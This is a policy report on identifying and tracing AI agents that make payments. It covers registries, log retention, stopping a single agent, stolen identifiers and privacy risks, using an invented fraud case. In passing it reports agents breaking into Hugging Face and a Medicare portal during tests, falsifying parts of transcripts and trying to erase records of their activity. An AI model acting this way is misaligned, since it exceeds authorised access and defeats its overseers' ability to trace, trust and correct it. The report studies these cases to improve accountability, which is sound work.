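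Hyundai Card says the test went well, according to PYMNTS's *Hyundai Card and JPMorgan Test AI Agents’ Payments Abilities* (2026). But the first phase connected only two agents, one at each of two companies that had agreed to work together. Both pilots are good evidence that the parts work together, but much weaker evidence that the checks would stop a determined fraudster or work between companies with no prior agreement. Neither company's account of success includes a measured reduction in fraud.

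In July, Visa and Lianlian (2026) announced what they called the first live business-to-business purchase by an AI agent in Greater China. The agent bought a product sample from a supplier, with support from a Visa directory of trusted agents. PYMNTS's *Hong Kong Tests ‘Know Your Agent’ Controls in Payment Workflows* (2026) reports that in August Hong Kong began testing ways to identify customers' agents.

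Many firms may settle for the simpler option of giving each agent its own corporate card and using the card number as a crude agent identifier. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) lists Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate among the companies that give agents corporate cards to pay vendors, book travel and buy supplies. If each agent has its own card, the issuer can set a limit on each one and block one without affecting the others, and shops don't have to change anything. However, the number doesn't give the shop any information about the agent or its deployer, and it doesn't distinguish sub-agents that share the card.

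Adoption may widen partly because honest agents also benefit from being recognised. Lev Brodsky of the payments company FinteqHub told Daly that fraud systems designed around human customers can mistake such agents for attackers. A bank that can verify an agent has less reason to block it. Merchants also have an incentive to accept signatures if they would otherwise turn away paying customers.

### How many agents identify themselves

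The best available count suggests that most agents don't yet identify themselves in a way that websites can check. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, examined 30 prominent agents. Of these, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Only seven published both a stable name for their web requests and the IP addresses they used, so that a website could check the name against the address. Nearly as many presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

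Even those seven mostly fall short of what a bank needs, because a name and a list of addresses identify a product, not the copy that sent a payment. Signing is stronger, and OpenAI has signed its ChatGPT agent's web requests since 2025. The index covers well-known products as of around the end of 2025, so it can't show what share of agent payments is signed now, and that share may have risen since. An executive at J.P. Morgan Payments told This Week in Fintech that adoption of agent identity standards was still early and the details weren't final.

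The US government has not settled on an approach either. NIST's February concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), a conference session on 10 November. The project was still at the planning stage by then. It would show how organisations can use commercially available technology to identify agents and control their access, and would produce a practical, voluntary guide for companies.

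Booth and colleagues are considering existing standards for it, including OAuth and SPIFFE. They asked for views on some problems that the invented payment also raises, including how to withdraw an agent's keys and how to connect its actions to a person's approval. But the first phase would cover agents that organisations use internally, where they have more control, and would leave out external agents from untrusted sources. The firm's bank could easily regard the payment agent as one of these external agents.

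## Tracing a harmful action back to a responsible party

After the $48,000 leaves the firm's account, the bank has to find out what sent it, prevent further losses and establish who should pay. The bank can start with the code on the payment, but several companies hold the rest of the evidence, and not all of them have to share it.

### From the alert to the principal

Suppose the payment leaves on a Monday at 10:01 with the code payer-1:90417. At 14:30 the supplier's bank warns that other people have complained about the same account. The trace then has seven steps, and the table shows roughly what each would take in the United States. A subpoena there is a legal demand for records, and a warrant also needs a judge's approval.

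| Step | Who holds the data | What it takes to get it | What can be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | The two banks | Nothing, for a bank's own records | The complaint may arrive weeks later |
| Code on the payment | The firm's bank | Nothing for the bank; a subpoena for outsiders | The agent logged in with a password and left no code |
| Registry entry | The registry's operator | Nothing if banks can look it up; a subpoena or court order for restricted parts | The entry is out of date |
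| Deployer | Its emergency contact | A request; a court order if it refuses | Nobody answers |
| Logs | The deployer, and perhaps its cloud company | The firm's consent; otherwise a subpoena, or a warrant for the content of conversations | The deployer has deleted them |
| Parent agent | The deployer that ran it | The same again for each company in the chain | Nobody recorded the link |
| Principal | The deployer's customer records | Consent, a subpoena or a court order | The named customer is a front person |

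In this case, consent is probably enough for most of the trace. The firm is the deployer's customer as well as the victim, so it can ask for its own logs and pass them to the bank. The trace gets much harder if it leads to someone who doesn't want to be found, such as whoever runs the fraudulent supplier's agent. The firm could sue that person as an unnamed defendant, then ask the court to let it demand the name from the other deployer. The police can often move faster, but they may not take up a $48,000 case. If the other deployer is abroad, a request through official channels can take months.

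An identifier doesn't remove these legal steps. In Chan and colleagues' scam-call scenario, the telephone company's records link each call to a sub-agent's identifier. This lets police know which deployers to approach, but Chan and colleagues expect that police may still need a warrant for the deployers' logs.

Each extra company also makes the trace more likely to fail. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, explain that an organisation can govern all of its own agents but loses that full control once they deal with other organisations' agents. Evidence is limited in much the same way. If a second company runs the payment agent, neither deployer can reconstruct the whole payment from its own logs.

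### The trace with and without identifiers

The following timeline is invented. It assumes that the deployer is honest in both cases and that, without identifiers, the firm's three agents share one API key.

| Time | With identifiers | Without identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 14:40 | The bank checks the code and blocks the payment agent | The bank freezes all online payments from the firm's account |
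| Monday 15:00 | The bank finds the deployer's emergency contact in the registry, and the deployer pauses the payment agent and its parent | The bank leaves a message for the firm's finance director |
| Monday 16:00 | The deployer finds the same fake invoice in two other customers' files and warns them | The deployer doesn't know that anything is wrong |
| Tuesday | The firm releases its logs to the bank | The director confirms that no employee sent the payment, and names the deployer |
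| Thursday | The firm has a new purchasing agent | The deployer narrows the search to three agents and stops them all |
| Weeks 3 to 10 | A court orders the supplier's bank to name the account holder | The same |

Identifiers save about three days here, though none on the court order. The first hour matters most, because the money may still be in the supplier's account and the other two customers may not have paid yet. Identifiers might save more time for a stranger harmed by the same agent who, unlike the firm, wouldn't already know who the deployer is.

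All of these times are guesses. A pilot could measure them by staging harmless test payments and comparing how long investigators take with the code and how long others take without it.

### The logs that must exist

A trace depends on four sets of records:

- The bank needs the signed order as it arrived, the result of its check and the public key it used. Deployers replace their keys, and without the old key nobody can repeat the check two years later.
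- The registry needs old versions of its entries, because the deployer on that Monday may not be the deployer today.
- The deployer needs to record each instance's customer, parent and system version, and every outside action it took. It also needs the material behind the payment, such as the invoice and the purchasing agent's instructions.
- The firm needs the limits and approvals it signed.

In the Chinese system, services that require proof of an agent's identity keep the proofs they check. He and colleagues intend a court to combine these proofs with a separate record that links the agent to a person. This is sensible because the person who runs the agent can't delete a record that someone else holds.

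Retention periods vary widely. Banks in most countries must keep transaction records for at least five years, but no comparable rule covers payment agents in general. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, though an agent that pays invoices probably won't count as high-risk. Some deployers delete data sooner to protect privacy. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI by default deleted API customers' inputs and outputs after 30 days. A US business can have up to a year to dispute an unauthorised transfer. By then, the bank could still have the code, but the deployer could have deleted the records that explain it.

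Deployers could keep a short record of each action for five years and the full content for about one year, or longer if there is a dispute. The short records would be cheap to store. If a deployer's agents take 10 million actions a day and each record is one kilobyte, five years of records come to about 18 terabytes, which would cost less than $400 a month at around two cents per gigabyte per month. The full content costs more to store and reveals far more about customers.

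On the first day, the bank should ask the deployer to preserve its logs. US authorities can require communications providers to keep existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek a warrant or court order. It is unclear how far that power covers AI deployers. Courts can go further. In May 2025, newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright wanted its chat logs as evidence, and a US court ordered the company to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted months and covered the conversations of many people who had nothing to do with the case.

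Logs can also be wrong. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents in one OpenAI test had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined, all on a small scale. The deployer should therefore store logs where its agents can't edit them, and an investigator should compare those logs with the bank's copy.

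### Stopping one agent without stopping the rest

The bank can refuse orders from payer-1:90417 immediately, but this protects only the bank's own customers. An online service could cancel the agent's access token or block its IP address, but Chan and colleagues point out that the agent could still turn to services it hadn't used before. The deployer can stop the agent everywhere by shutting down that instance and withdrawing its key, while other customers' agents keep working.

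After stopping the payment agent, the deployer also has to pause its parent, the purchasing agent. If the parent still treats the fake invoice as genuine, it could create another payment agent, payer-1:90418, seconds later and try again. The deployer then has to check the parent's other sub-agents. Someone also has to deal with the orders the payment agent sent before it stopped, since more of them may be waiting at the bank.

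If the payment system itself has a flaw, every copy may have it, so the bank can use the first part of the code to block them all instead of stopping just one agent. OpenAI faced this kind of shared problem after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. According to its technical report, within three days of linking the agents to the break-in, OpenAI had shut down all the work it knew of that used the same family of research models. Six days later, on 29 July, it found and shut down one more version of the model.

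He and colleagues describe a registry with an even broader power, which they call a pseudonymous kill switch. It can cut off all of a person's agents without learning the person's name. They acknowledge several open questions, including which agencies can request it and how someone can appeal. A firm that relies on agents for its purchasing might lose more than $48,000 if a mistake kept it from buying anything for a week.

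### Whether other safeguards could replace attribution

He and colleagues argue that monitoring, reputation and prevention can't replace a path to a legally responsible party. If the bank could record everything the payment agent did but couldn't find out who was behind it, the bank would have nobody to sue. A reputation system would lower the agent's score, which might protect the next victim but wouldn't return the $48,000. Spending limits and other preventive controls would stop many losses, but not all, and someone still has to be legally responsible for the rest.

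They conclude that only attribution has legal force, and define attribution as a reliable way to trace a harmful action to a specific legal person, which investigators can use only through due legal process. They see the other methods as complementary, and limit their conclusion to actions with legal consequences, such as fraud and breach of contract.

The argument is sound but close to true by definition, since a lawsuit needs a defendant. It explains less convincingly how victims get their money back. Since October 2024, UK rules have required banks to reimburse many victims of payment fraud, including very small businesses, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks usually split the cost, whether or not anyone finds the fraudster. British motor insurers also fund compensation for victims of untraced hit-and-run drivers. These schemes still need a responsible party, but that party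 is a bank or insurer whose identity is already known.

Tracing an action to a definite person may also do little to help a victim. The person may have no money, or may be a front for someone else, as He and colleagues concede. In their system, the small firm couldn't find out for itself who was behind a fraudulent agent. It would have to persuade the authorities to run a trace, which they might not do for a small loss. He and colleagues defend this restriction because if victims could unmask people themselves, so could the companies that the system is meant to keep from learning people's identities.

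Hiding the principal also weakens the other safeguards. A shop can ban an agent but not the person behind it, who can then link a new agent that has a clean record. He and colleagues acknowledge this.

A narrower version of the argument is convincing. Without attribution, neither a victim nor the state can take action against whoever was at fault, and the prospect of such action gives principals and deployers a reason to be careful. But attribution is a poor substitute for prevention. A working $5,000 limit would have stopped the $48,000 payment at far lower cost than any trace.

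### Who pays once the principal is known

In the invented case, the trace leads back to the small firm, which authorised the purchasing agent. That makes the firm the principal, but it is also the victim. Who should bear the loss depends on why the payment went through:

- If an employee raised the limit to $50,000 and ignored a warning about the supplier, the firm will probably bear the loss.
- If the deployer's software failed to apply the $5,000 limit, the firm may have a claim against the deployer. The contract could cap that claim at a year's fees, which might be only $1,200.
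- If the developer knew that its model was easy to fool with fake invoices and didn't warn the deployer, the deployer may have a claim against the developer.

All three could be true at once. The identifier helps an investigator find the right agent and system version, but it doesn't show whether anyone was careless. Evidence of carelessness comes from the logs, the contracts, and the developer's test results, which the firm may have to sue to get.

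The law gives only partial guidance. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information from its website's chatbot, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling counts against a company that tries to blame its agent, but the case didn't involve a chain of companies. New EU rules on defective products, which apply from 9 December 2026, cover software. They wouldn't help the firm, though, because only individuals can claim under them, and not for purely financial losses.

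### Attribution in the 2026 incidents

AI agents broke into several outside computer systems in 2026, mostly during their developers' tests or training. These incidents are good evidence of how hard it can be to find out whose agent did something, though none of them was a payment fraud.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an OpenAI security test compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and had a log of more than 17,000 events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it used AI to reconstruct the intrusion in hours, which would usually have taken days. Hugging Face knew what the agents had done but not which model they ran on. It reported the incident to law enforcement.

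The two companies traced the intrusion to OpenAI's agents by comparing records. According to OpenAI's report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to some Hugging Face credentials that its agents had collected. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an account on another service that OpenAI was investigating. By then the intrusion had been over for a week. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which cites people familiar with the investigation, reported that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

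An identifier attached by the agents probably wouldn't have helped. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet, so it had no reason to give them identifiers for outside services. A shared list of emergency contacts looks more useful. With one, Hugging Face could have sent its clues to every large developer as soon as it had them and asked each to check its systems.

The Medicare case took much longer. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare,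 on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody looked at it for almost 36 hours. The article's timeline includes no sign that the agency had noticed the breach before then.

In this case, the developer, OpenAI, identified the source from records it still had. If OpenAI had deleted them after 30 days, it might never have identified the source. With an identifier on the agent's requests, Services Australia could have known whom to call, but only if someone there had noticed the requests. The identifier also wouldn't have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI's internal record and its email. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

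Developers may also have reasons to stay quiet. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed its agents' role in taking over a German wiki only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them not to talk. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. An identifier that outsiders could look up would make such incidents harder to keep quiet.

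Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes four incidents in which its Claude models entered outside systems during tests. That account also comes from the developer, so it is weak evidence of how well an outsider could have traced the models.

Outsiders can sometimes trace an action to its source, though with less certainty. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) identifies about 30,000 scans in a web security service's public records that may have come from agents. It grades its evidence by confidence and links at least some of the activity to agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the forensics company Asymmetric Security traced the collection of mostly public data from 55 websites to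 OpenAI's agents, and found signs that the agents had tried to erase records of their activity.

These methods can't always show whether one agent or several acted. Cable and colleagues found that agents targeted the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June, but the tabled documents describe an attempt on the same institute shortly before the Medicare breach on 19 June. Two agents could have been involved, or one agent could have tried twice. A code for each instance would settle the question if the agents carried one.

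### Stolen codes and false accusations

Criminals have a reason to steal identifiers, so identifiers are least reliable for crimes, where investigators most need them. Suppose agents make a million payments, 100 of them are fraudulent, and 30 of the frauds carry a stolen identifier. The identifiers are correct on 99.997% of all payments, but an investigator who always trusts them will suspect the wrong party in 30% of the frauds.

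The Hugging Face incident involved a similar risk. The agents used credentials that belonged to some of the platform's users, so the access records for those accounts could have pointed to people who had done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that innocent users may lack the money or expertise to show that an identifier system has failed. They recommend that everyone who can look up a stolen identifier be able to see that it is compromised. The registry should also give the date of the theft, if known, because payments made before then may still be genuine.

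He and colleagues claim that nobody can frame an innocent principal in their system, because an attacker can't forge the link between a person and an agent. But their analysis excludes attacks that compromise the principal's device or keys. Someone who steals the small firm's key can use the genuine link the firm has already made, without having to forge one.

Courts can put too much faith in computer records. In the UK, more than 900 people who ran local post offices were convicted between 1999 and 2015 in cases that relied on faulty accounting software called Horizon. English law presumed that computers worked properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the defendants had little access to the records that could have shown the errors. A firm accused because of an agent's code would have the same difficulty if only the deployer held the logs.

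Chan and colleagues therefore advise against treating an identifier as sole or conclusive evidence. At least one other piece of evidence should come from somebody who neither issued the identifier nor gains from the accusation. For the invented payment, the email that delivered the invoice and the supplier's bank records would help. The accused should also get the logs in time to have an expert examine them.

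The evidence the bank needs should depend on what it plans to do. The code alone is enough to justify holding a payment for an hour or pausing one agent, because the bank can easily undo either step. Before it closes the firm's account or accuses an employee of fraud, it should have evidence that would still be convincing if the code turned out to be stolen.

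## What an identifier reveals about the person behind the agent

A record of what the small firm's agents did in the invented case would mostly reveal business secrets. A record of a personal agent reveals much more, because nearly everything the agent does reflects what its user wants. Suppose the firm's finance director also has an agent at home, with the invented code home-2:33871. It orders her groceries, renews a prescription, books a monthly train to the town where her mother lives and compares the fees of divorce lawyers. Anyone who reads that record learns far more about her health, family and marriage than about the agent.

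How much an identifier reveals depends on how long it lasts. An agent that starts a new chat for each errand would get a new identifier each time and leave short, separate records. But people want a personal agent to remember their prescriptions and seat preferences. An agent that keeps its history for years would also keep its identifier for years, which would then single out its user almost as well as a name.

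### How a few purchases can identify someone

Such a record can identify a person even if it leaves out their real name. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million web searches with a number in place of each user's name. Within days, New York Times reporters had used the searches of user 4417749 to identify her as a 62-year-old widow in Georgia.

Some simple arithmetic shows why this takes so little information. Suppose a colleague knows a few things the finance director bought, and gets hold of a file of purchases by a million people's agents, listed by code. If there are N people in the file and each known purchase fits a share p of them, about N × p^k people fit k purchases. With N at one million and p at 1 in 100, the numbers fall quickly:

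| Known purchases | People who fit by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.01 |

The director's code always matches, because the purchases are hers. After three purchases, the colleague would expect about one stranger's code to match too. After four, there is only about a 1% chance that any stranger's code matches, so a matching code is almost certainly hers, and the colleague can read everything else recorded under it.

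The formula assumes that purchases are independent, meaning that people who fit one are no more likely than anyone else to fit the next. Real purchases are often related. If all four come from shops in the station where she changes trains, thousands of commuters may have similar records. If half of the people who fit one purchase also fit the next, four purchases leave 1,250 people instead of 0.01. The formula can also overestimate the number of matches, since very few people buy fishing bait in one town and see a dentist in another on the same day.

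*A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) shows that common rules of thumb give badly wrong estimates of how identification works in larger populations. In one example, a method that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000 would identify only about 21% in a group of 10,000. Finding out how identifiable people are requires looking at real records.

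### The credit-card study and its critics

*Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people could be re-identified from three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops, all in one country. The data included the shop, day and price of each purchase, but no names or account numbers. For each person, the researchers picked a few purchases at random and counted how many people had bought something at the same shops on the same days. If only one person had, they treated that person as re-identified.

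Four purchases were enough to single out 90% of people. Knowing roughly what each purchase cost raised the risk of being singled out by 22% on average. The researchers then blurred the data by grouping 350 shops together, giving only a 15-day period for each purchase and rounding prices heavily. After that, four purchases singled out fewer than 15% of people, but ten still singled out more than 80%, and an agent can easily leave ten records in a morning.

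Three specialists in anonymisation objected in *Science* the following year. Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2018), in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, a later posting of their comment, make three points:

- The 1.1 million customers were probably only part of the country's population, so someone who was unique in the data might have had a double outside it.
- Being unique isn't the same as being identified. An attacker still needs a source with names in it, such as an electoral roll.
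- The blurring was crude. A better method, k-anonymity, alters the data until each record looks the same as at least k − 1 others, which leaves an attacker with a 1 in k chance of picking the right one. It worked on an artificial version of the records of nearly 4 million Californian hospital patients.

De Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"*, replied that the hospital data was nothing like modern behavioural records, on which such methods fail. Later work weakened the first objection, at least for location data. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, estimated that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. The lowest figure they could prove was 22% with four points, but 87% with five. An attacker may not need to be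 certain anyway, as *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) points out, because a blackmailer or an advertiser can act on a good guess.

The critics were right that the study measured uniqueness, so its 90% isn't the share of people whom a stranger could name. But their other objections carry less weight for agent identifiers. Once a shop delivers a parcel to the director's home, its records link her name and address to home-2:33871. Anyone who gets that record can identify her in every other record with the same code, without any calculation. And k-anonymity requires somebody to collect all the records and blur them before release, but each shop would hold its own exact records of an agent, and each agent's code is unique by design.

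### AI makes identification cheaper

Putting names to anonymous records used to take skilled people many hours. Thees, Müller and Templ tested whether AI agents could do it in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026). They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone locations around each person's real home and workplace. Using only public web pages, the agents correctly named 18 of the 43 and gave one wrong name. Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average. A personal agent that arranges deliveries and taxis would leave similar clues about where its user lives and works.

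Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated two famous cases. In one, each model received two of a person's film ratings, with errors added, and had to find that person among 1,000 Netflix customers. GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 53.3%, compared with 56% to 60% for an older method that experts had designed for the purpose. In the other, an agent with web access examined 40 of the old AOL search histories and named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm. Both studies used models that are no longer the strongest available, so the results probably understate what an attacker could do at the end of 2026.

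An agent's network traffic can also reveal information about its user. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) found that a research agent contacts 70 to 140 web domains for a single question. An internet provider can't read the encrypted pages, but it can see which sites the agent visits and when. From this alone, the researchers recovered over 73% of the content of users' questions, by their own measure of similarity. Over several sessions, they also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits, though they tested this on invented people.

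Websites can also tell which agent product is visiting. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a site that distinguished six products with 100% accuracy from details of their connections, timing and mouse movements, but it did not identify the users. These findings show that agent activity can reveal a great deal, but also that much of that information leaks even without an identifier.

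### How the records could harm people

Shops could combine their records about a customer. If a pharmacy and a supermarket both see home-2:33871, they can match their records with one database query, and the supermarket learns about the director's prescription. Neither shop needs her name to change the prices or offers they show her agent. Even a scheme that hides names carefully can allow this. The Chinese system that He and colleagues describe also gives each agent a nationally unified address, which any two services that record it could use to match their files.

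If the table that links codes to users leaked, every record kept under those codes would have a name on it, including records from years earlier. The director could get a new code, but it would protect only what her agent did afterwards, and perhaps not even that, because people's habits can link a new code to an old one. Tournier and de Montjoye (2022), in *Expanding the attack surface*, correctly matched 65% of 85,000 online grocery customers by comparing what they had bought in two separate periods.

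Deployers could also expose people when they share logs to investigate a fault or a fraud. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, tested this on invented customer data. Ordinary redaction software missed encoded e-mail addresses, and a program that looked for such remnants could identify the customer in 225 of 240 cases. Consistent pseudonyms stopped that program from identifying anyone. But an attacker who knew how many records each customer had could still identify the customer in 97 of the 240 cases, because the logs included a count of the records. When the researchers removed certain counts from one version of the logs, this attack failed and their main diagnostic program could still fix the faults.

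Governments could demand the records. A fraud investigation traces one suspicious payment to one person, but the same data would let an authority ask a clinic or a bookshop for the code of every agent that visited, then ask deployers for the names of the people behind them. After a fatal arson attack in 2020, Denver police similarly had Google search its records for anyone who had looked up the address of the house. They found the culprits, which is why such requests are tempting, but the search covered the records of huge numbers of innocent people. The US Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers have no constitutional privacy right in their bank's records, so the main limits on such demands come from ordinary legislation.

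Organisations tend to find new uses for an identifier once it exists. The US government created Social Security numbers in 1936 to keep track of workers' earnings. For decades the cards carried the words "not for identification", yet banks, employers and hospitals came to use the numbers to identify people. An agent identifier that everyone must carry for fraud prevention would be just as convenient for tax audits, immigration checks or insurance pricing. Each new use might look reasonable by itself, but people who accepted the identifier to prevent fraud would have agreed only to that use.

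Companies could also use the records to score agents and turn some away. Suppose 10 million people have one agent each, 0.1% of the agents are fraudulent, and a scoring system classifies 99% of both fraudulent and legitimate agents correctly. It would catch 9,900 of the 10,000 fraudulent agents but also flag 99,900 legitimate ones, so 91% of the agents it flagged would be legitimate. If shops shared the score, an innocent user could lose access to all of them at once. Someone with a new agent and no history might also get a poor score. The incident records that Chan and colleagues would link to an identifier could cover everything tied to a particular user. A bank would find these records useful, but a user would need a way to see and correct them.

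Finally, a code lets an attacker recognise a target. The fraudster in the invented case knows that buyer-3:58102 accepted a fake invoice, and could send it another or sell its code to others. If the code also reveals the system version, a criminal can look up which tricks work on that version and show them only to vulnerable agents. An advertiser could raise the price for an agent that has never turned down an offer. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that websites can already adapt their tricks to the product, so a stable code mainly adds the ability to single out one user's agent and remember how it behaved.

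### Codes under EU data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identified or identifiable living person. The payment agent's code mostly falls outside it because the code points to a company, unless it also points to an employee. The director's deployer knows that home-2:33871 is her personal agent, so for the deployer the code and everything linked to it are personal data. The deployer needs a legal basis to use them, has to keep them secure and can't freely reuse them for another purpose.

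The code's status is less clear for a shop that can't look up the name. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) addressed a similar question. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the EU's Single Resolution Board asked former shareholders and creditors for comments. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under codes instead of names, without first telling the people who wrote them, some of whom complained.

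The Court decided that data under a code may not be personal data for a recipient who really can't identify the people. But the board's duty to inform people applied when it collected the comments and depended on what the board knew, so it should have told them about the transfer whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data identically. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar approach into the GDPR.

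Applied to agents, the ruling suggests that a deployer must tell the director which parties will receive her agent's code, even if those parties can't identify her. A shop that delivers to her home clearly holds personal data, but a website that sells her agent a weather forecast and sees only the code might not.

Even that website can't be sure, because the test is whether someone could identify her by means that are reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and technology available. Thees and colleagues argue that AI agents make identification more likely to meet this test, because they take $2.24 and 17 minutes per person. A good tracing system could have the same effect. In 2016 the Court held that a visitor's changing internet address could be personal data for a website, because after an attack the website could legally have the authorities get the visitor's name from the internet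 provider. An agent's code might likewise be personal data for a merchant that could have it traced in the same way. Easier tracing could therefore bring more of the companies that receive these codes under the GDPR, which would protect users but add to the cost.

### What regulators have said about agents

Data-protection authorities have begun to publish their views on AI agents. Egemenoglu's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* lists four documents, one from the EU's data-protection supervisor in November 2025 and the others from the UK, Spanish and Turkish authorities between January and March 2026. The documents vary in weight. The UK report states that it isn't guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*. According to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI the ICO's early thoughts on the data protection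 implications* (2026), the UK regulator is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. That code should matter more than the report.

Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, went into more detail in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), its guidelines for organisations that use agents to process personal data. According to Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD*, data-protection law doesn't cover an outside service if an agent retrieves only non-personal data from it and the service can't identify any user. A stable code on each request could make users identifiable and end that exemption. Companies that don't want the legal duties would then have a reason to refuse the codes, or at least to delete them quickly.

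More may follow soon. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many large technology companies for the whole EU. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* of 4 December 2026, it said it had been in talks with several of those companies about AI agents in recent weeks.

### What banks and card networks already know

A fair objection to all these worries is that the finance director has little financial privacy to lose. Her bank knows her name and sees every payment, and the card network sees her card at one shop after another. She gives shops her e-mail address and phone number, which they can already use to match their records. What matters is how much an agent identifier would add:

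| Who is watching | What they can see without an identifier | What a stable code would add |
|---|---|---|
| Her bank | Her name, and the payee, amount and date of each payment | Which agent paid, and who runs it |
| The card network | The shop, amount and date of each card payment | A link between payments by the same agent on different cards |
| A shop | Her orders and address, and probably which agent product she uses | Her agent's visits without a login, and a way to match them with other shops' records |
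| Her internet provider | Which sites the agent contacts, and when | Nothing, if the code is inside the encrypted request |
| The operator of a registry | Nothing | Each occasion on which a shop looks up her agent |

An agent identifier would add little to what the bank knows about a customer but more to what shops know, partly because it could undo an existing protection. A card token that works at only one shop prevents the next shop from recognising the same card, but an agent identifier that is the same at both would let them recognise the customer anyway.

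An identifier's biggest effect on privacy is that it can expose activity that never leads to a payment. If a woman uses an agent to find a divorce lawyer, her bank would see the fee to the lawyer she hired, but not the five she decided against or the questions her agent asked them. If the agent shows the same identifier on every visit, all of this can end up in one record. The operator of the identifier registry could build up a similar picture from the lookups alone, and unlike the bank, it would have had no previous access to her affairs.

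The director would therefore lose little privacy if only her bank could read the code. Most of the risk comes from letting shops, websites and a registry all see the same code, especially when her agent is only browsing.

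## Limiting who can link an agent to a person

The finance director in the invented case could use her personal agent, home-2:33871, without showing every shop the same permanent code. The simplest way is to change the code often. More complex methods let the agent prove a fact about her without giving any code, or keep her name sealed until a court asks for it. All of these methods remove information that somebody could use against fraud.

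### Codes that change

A deployer can give an agent a new code every day and keep a private table of the old ones. A bookshop could then link two visits on the same day, but not visits on different days, unless the director logged in or gave her address. Contact-tracing apps used this idea during the Covid-19 pandemic, with phones broadcasting codes that changed every 10 to 20 minutes.

This takes almost no resources, and a court can still get her name from the deployer while the table exists. But an agent that cheats a shop has a clean record the next day. Her bank can identify her from her account, but it can't compare a payment with the agent's past behaviour. A supervisor needs the deployer's help to match reports from two banks.

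A pairwise pseudonym solves part of this problem. It is a code for one party that is different for each organisation that sees it. The deployer computes it from a secret key, the agent's internal code and the organisation's name. The bookshop might always see 7c1e and the supermarket always b94a. Each shop can recognise the agent, remember its purchases and ban it, but the two can't use the codes to match their files.

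The agent's signing keys have to differ between sites too, because a public key that is the same everywhere is itself a permanent identifier. Passkeys, which replace passwords on many websites, already use a separate key for each site, and *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes the same for agents. The deployer's web address can also identify a person. It reveals little if the deployer has a million customers, but if the director runs her agent from her own web address, every shop sees an address that belongs only to her.

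With pairwise codes, the deployer can still link everything, so a court can trace the agent. Supervisors, however, can't match codes from different banks unless the deployer translates them. Bans are also less effective when users can easily get new codes. EU law requires digital identity wallets, apps that hold a person's state-issued identity data, to create a separate pseudonym for an organisation on request. But Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, notes that under the current design a user may hold several pseudonyms at one organisation and delete them, so a banned customer could return under a new pseudonym.

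### Proving a fact without handing over the record

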